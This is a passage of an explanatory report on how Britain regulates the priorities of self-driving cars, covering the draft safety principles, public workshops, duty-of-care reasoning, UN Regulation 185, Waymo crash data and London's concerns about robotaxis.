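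The lack of data is a serious problem. In August 2026 Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, approved a one-year trial of up to 15 vehicles with a driver at the wheel, according to the London Assembly. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, the trial would cover 750,000 miles. At the American rate that Goodall quoted, one vehicle in a fatal crash for every 65 million miles, 15 ordinary cars covering that distance each year would take about 87 years, on average, to have one fatal crash.

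But this argument applies only to numerical targets for crashes. The department could still set numbers for the car's behaviour, such as the response time in Mobileye's formula or the distance at which a car must be able to stop for someone who steps out from behind a van. Inspectors could check those on a test track before the car carried any passengers.

The department also left out a principle on explainability, the ability to give reasons for what a car did. It thinks explainability and cyber security are better dealt with in other parts of the regulatory framework, but it names a document setting out its approach only for cyber security. techUK has asked for a public map of where the framework deals with each excluded concern, which would show whether any part of it covers explainability.

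### Six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and Norfolk

The Department for Transport had also commissioned public workshops to find out what people understand by careful and competent driving. The results are in its *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). One of the researchers was Nick Reed, who had earlier proposed that governments set ethical goal functions.

The team held separate workshops for drivers and non-drivers in Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle, a village in Norfolk. The 84 participants watched a video, questioned an expert, discussed accident statistics and worked through driving scenarios. They filled in a survey before and after.

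| Is "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

The increase in support depended on how the organisers presented the standard. Many participants first thought it meant average driving, and accepted it only after seeing a graph that placed it well above average. The researchers recommend defining it as the standard of "the very best drivers". The standard in the draft statement is only better than average, so the 72.6% may have approved of a stricter standard than the government has proposed.

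Participants mostly described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards or leaving space for cyclists, and rarely in terms of casualty rates. This supports the department's decision to base its principles on behaviours. But the behaviours they wanted sometimes conflicted. Some rural drivers wanted self-driving cars to cross road markings when a safe manoeuvre required it, and worried that excessive caution would frustrate other drivers. Some rural non-drivers wanted the cars never to deviate from the Highway Code, and some non-drivers in Stirling wanted them to drive more slowly than people do.

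The researchers didn't try to measure how common each view was, and they recommend a larger, representative study of which behaviours matter most. So the public has helped to write the list of principles but hasn't been asked to rank them.

Participants had firmer views on who should check the cars, and they rejected letting companies assess themselves. When asked which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits and 16 chose real-world safety outcomes. Several also wanted clear explanations of how a car handles unusual situations, which makes the lack of a principle on explainability harder to defend.

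### Can the law and a duty of care replace a ranking?

The principles may not need to be ranked. Christian Gerdes, who had earlier proposed coding collision avoidance as a constraint, later led work at Stanford and Ford on the idea that existing law already defines a car's duties to others. Under this approach, a car should obey traffic law and meet its duty of care, which is the duty to take reasonable care not to injure people. If somebody else breaches their duty and causes an emergency, the car should do what it can to avoid the crash without breaching its duty to a third person.

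This works well for many of the dilemmas in the Moral Machine. If three people run into the road and the car can avoid them only by driving onto a pavement where someone is standing, it brakes as hard as it can and stays on the road. It doesn't need to count the victims or compare their ages. People can also predict this response, because they already expect it of human drivers.

This answer still involves a ranking, since the person on the pavement has priority over the people who caused the emergency. nuTonomy's researchers wrote much the same priority into their rule about collisions that are the car's fault. But courts developed this ranking in public over many years, which gives it a better claim to legitimacy than a company's private settings.

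It helps much less when the law permits several speeds. The Waymo that hit a girl in Santa Monica was within the speed limit, and it would also have been within the limit at 10 mph. On the street with parked vans, a careful driver might choose 20 km/h, or might choose 30 km/h to save time at a slightly higher risk.

One way to settle such cases is to ask what reasonable care costs. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947: a person is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it prevents, multiplied by the probability of that harm. English courts weigh similar factors without a formula. At the official American prices, and with one passenger, the results for the four options are:

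- Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h costs 14.5 cents of time and prevents 55.8 cents of expected harm, so a careful driver slows down.
- Slowing further to 20 km/h costs 18.2 cents and prevents 9.9 cents, so it isn't required.
- Keeping farther from the vans at 30 km/h costs nothing and prevents 4.4 cents, so it is required.

The duty of care therefore leads to option D, but only because somebody has put a price on deaths, injuries and time. On this reading, the duty is a weighted sum and has the same weakness as official prices. With five people in the car, driving at 50 km/h would no longer count as negligent.

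The duty of care is a good way to rule out unacceptable driving, but it leaves most of the everyday trade-off between safety and time to the company that chooses a fleet's settings. Gerdes' position could be defended on the grounds that choosing between 20 and 30 km/h is legitimate discretion, which human drivers have too. But millions of drivers use that discretion differently and each answers for it, while a fleet uses it the same way on every trip, and the company earns more when its cars are faster.

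### What the UN regulation adds

The international rules that the department wanted to match are in UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems, which countries adopted in June 2026. The Department for Transport expected it to come into force in early 2027. It requires a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and free from unreasonable risk. To show this, a manufacturer needs:

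- a safety management system, which covers how the company finds and controls risks
- a safety case, a structured argument made up of claims and the evidence for them
- monitoring of the cars in service, with reports to the authorities
- stored data that investigators can use after an incident.

A safety case is the natural place to state priorities. The manufacturer might claim that its cars pass the parked vans at a safe speed, argue that the cars can stop for anyone who steps out 20 m ahead, and support this with simulations and track tests. An assessor could then ask why the company didn't choose 10 m, which would require a lower speed.

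But a manufacturer can also show that the overall risk is reasonable without explaining how the car trades one risk for another. "Unreasonable" sets a threshold that different rankings can pass. The safety case goes to the approval authority, so the public would learn about the 20 m only if somebody published it.

### What crash rates can reveal

The Department for Transport cites peer-reviewed research by Waymo to support its expectations. The research covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which also used Waymo's data, found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

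These large reductions make it hard to argue that Waymo's cars are generally more dangerous than human drivers. But they come from one company in a few American cities, and the 56.7 million miles are only about a fifth of what Waymo had driven by June 2026. The comparison is also mostly with average drivers, not careful and competent ones. The London Assembly notes that sceptics doubt that the comparisons are like for like and that the cars have driven far enough.

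The sceptics are right about deaths, because driving 56.7 million miles without a fatal crash would be weak evidence about a car's risk of killing someone. At the American rate that Goodall quoted, human drivers would be expected to have about 0.9 fatal crashes over that distance, and there is a 42% chance that they would have none.

Crash rates are even less informative about priorities. If two fleets each passed the parked vans a billion times, each would drive about 311 million miles, more than Waymo's driverless total in June 2026. A fleet that always chose B could expect 4 deaths and 60 serious injuries, while one that always chose D could expect 5 deaths and 20 serious injuries. The difference in injuries would be obvious, but the difference in deaths would be too small to distinguish from random variation. The first fleet's record would therefore look worse, and nobody could tell from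 the statistics that it was putting deaths first.

Pedestrians may be easier to avoid than cyclists because they move more slowly, so the larger reduction for pedestrians does not mean that Waymo values them more. The rates are still a useful check on principle 6, because a rise in injuries to one group would appear in them even if nobody had intended it. But to find out how much safety a company gives up for speed, a regulator would also need to compare speeds, clearances and journey times on similar streets.

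### What London wants from these services

The objectives missing from the national principles have come up again in local politics. A company that wants to run a driverless passenger service in London needs a government permit, which the government can't grant without Transport for London's consent. According to Wright, none of the three companies planning such services had applied for a permit by mid-October 2026.

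That month the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) examined what TfL should consider before consenting. The committee, part of the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, warned that the cars could delay buses, add to pollution outside schools and block busy junctions. It had heard of cars hesitating or making unexpected manoeuvres, and it wasn't convinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's more complicated streets.

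The London Assembly Transport Committee (2026) judged the services by the mayor's transport strategy. Its call for evidence listed the strategy's "Vision Zero" for road safety, a 10% to 15% cut in traffic, and a target for 80% of trips to be on foot, by bicycle or by public transport. Even a perfectly careful and competent robotaxi could set back the traffic and 80% targets by attracting people who would otherwise have taken the bus. It could also undermine the act's second aim, because roads may become more dangerous if safe cars replace trips that were even safer.

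Wright summarises the recommendations as strict safety standards, better arrangements with the police and emergency services, comprehensive data sharing and compulsory monitoring of empty miles. The committee also wants TfL to take over permits from the government. It had not heard enough evidence that London should welcome the services, and would rather start with the city's transport problems and ask which ones the technology could solve. In December, the London Assembly's *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* (2026) followed up by calling for research into a model led by public transport.

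Londoners seem to share the doubts. In a YouGov survey for the committee, 42% opposed introducing robotaxis and 29% supported it. Their main worries included road danger (41%) and technical failure (39%), the London Assembly reported. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, has called for a cap on the number of robotaxis, according to Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses as robotaxis prepare*.

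In its reply to the report, techUK objected that the committee wanted London to depart from the national safety standard. It argued that other cities would follow, and that the differing local standards would raise costs without making anyone safer. This is a good argument against a separate London definition of careful driving, since a car shouldn't need different software in every city. It doesn't apply to empty miles or traffic levels, because the national principles set no standard for either.

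### The links of accountability

The public can control how a car ranks its objectives only if the ranking is published, elected representatives approve it, and independent testers check that cars follow it. Incidents must also be recorded and violations penalized, and there must be a way to revise the ranking.

| Link | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Published order | None, since the ten principles are unranked | None, though recall reports reveal some settings |
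| Democratic approval | Parliament must approve the final statement | No equivalent federal vote |
| Independent testing | The government authorises cars before use | Manufacturers certify their own cars |
| Incident records | Legal powers to demand data, with details to come | Federal investigations and recall reports |
| Sanctions | Civil and regulatory sanctions in the act | Mainly investigations and recalls |
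| Revision | A yearly report on the fleet, but no date for revising the principles | Mostly after crashes or complaints |

On paper, Britain has more of these links than the United States, but most are not yet in operation. American regulators have already acted on Tesla's rolling stops and Waymo's school-bus violations, but only after the cars had been on public roads for some time.

Britain's draft safety principles have no agreed order of priority, which weakens both the testing and the parliamentary vote that follow. Two government agencies, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency and the Vehicle Certification Agency, have adapted the human driving test into a set of competencies for self-driving cars, initially for the pilots. An examiner can use these to check whether a car signals, keeps its distance and reacts to hazards. But if a car mounts the pavement to avoid a cyclist, the examiner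 has no ranking of principles to mark it against. Parliament will likewise vote on ten aims that hardly anyone opposes, but not on what a car should do when two of them conflict.

The guidance that techUK wants could fill much of this gap without a complete ranking. The department could publish a few dozen worked examples of conflicts, such as the pavement case or the street with parked vans, and explain what behaviour it expects in each and why. Developers would know what to aim for, examiners could test for it, and MPs could object to specific choices.

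The act gives the government powers to demand data and creates an independent investigation function. But as with the German records, incident records that contain only the car's speed and position wouldn't show which alternatives it rejected. The department could require companies to store those alternatives and their scores, at least for cars with a separate planner. For a car trained end to end, investigators would have to replay the incident in simulation with small changes and see how the car's behaviour changes.

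The national government controls sanctions, even for problems that mainly affect one city. TfL can refuse consent at the start, but Wright reports that its strategy director, Christina Calderato, told the committee it has "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". If a company made its London cars more assertive a year after launch, as Waymo did in San Francisco, TfL could complain to the government but couldn't withdraw its consent.

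The yearly report on the fleet is the most promising way to get the principles revised, because the law requires it whether or not there has been a scandal. It must cover how well the cars perform against the principles and the act's two aims. If it also included average speeds past parked vehicles, clearances from cyclists and injuries for each group of road users, MPs could see when a software update had saved passengers time but made pedestrians less safe. The department hasn't yet decided which measures to use.
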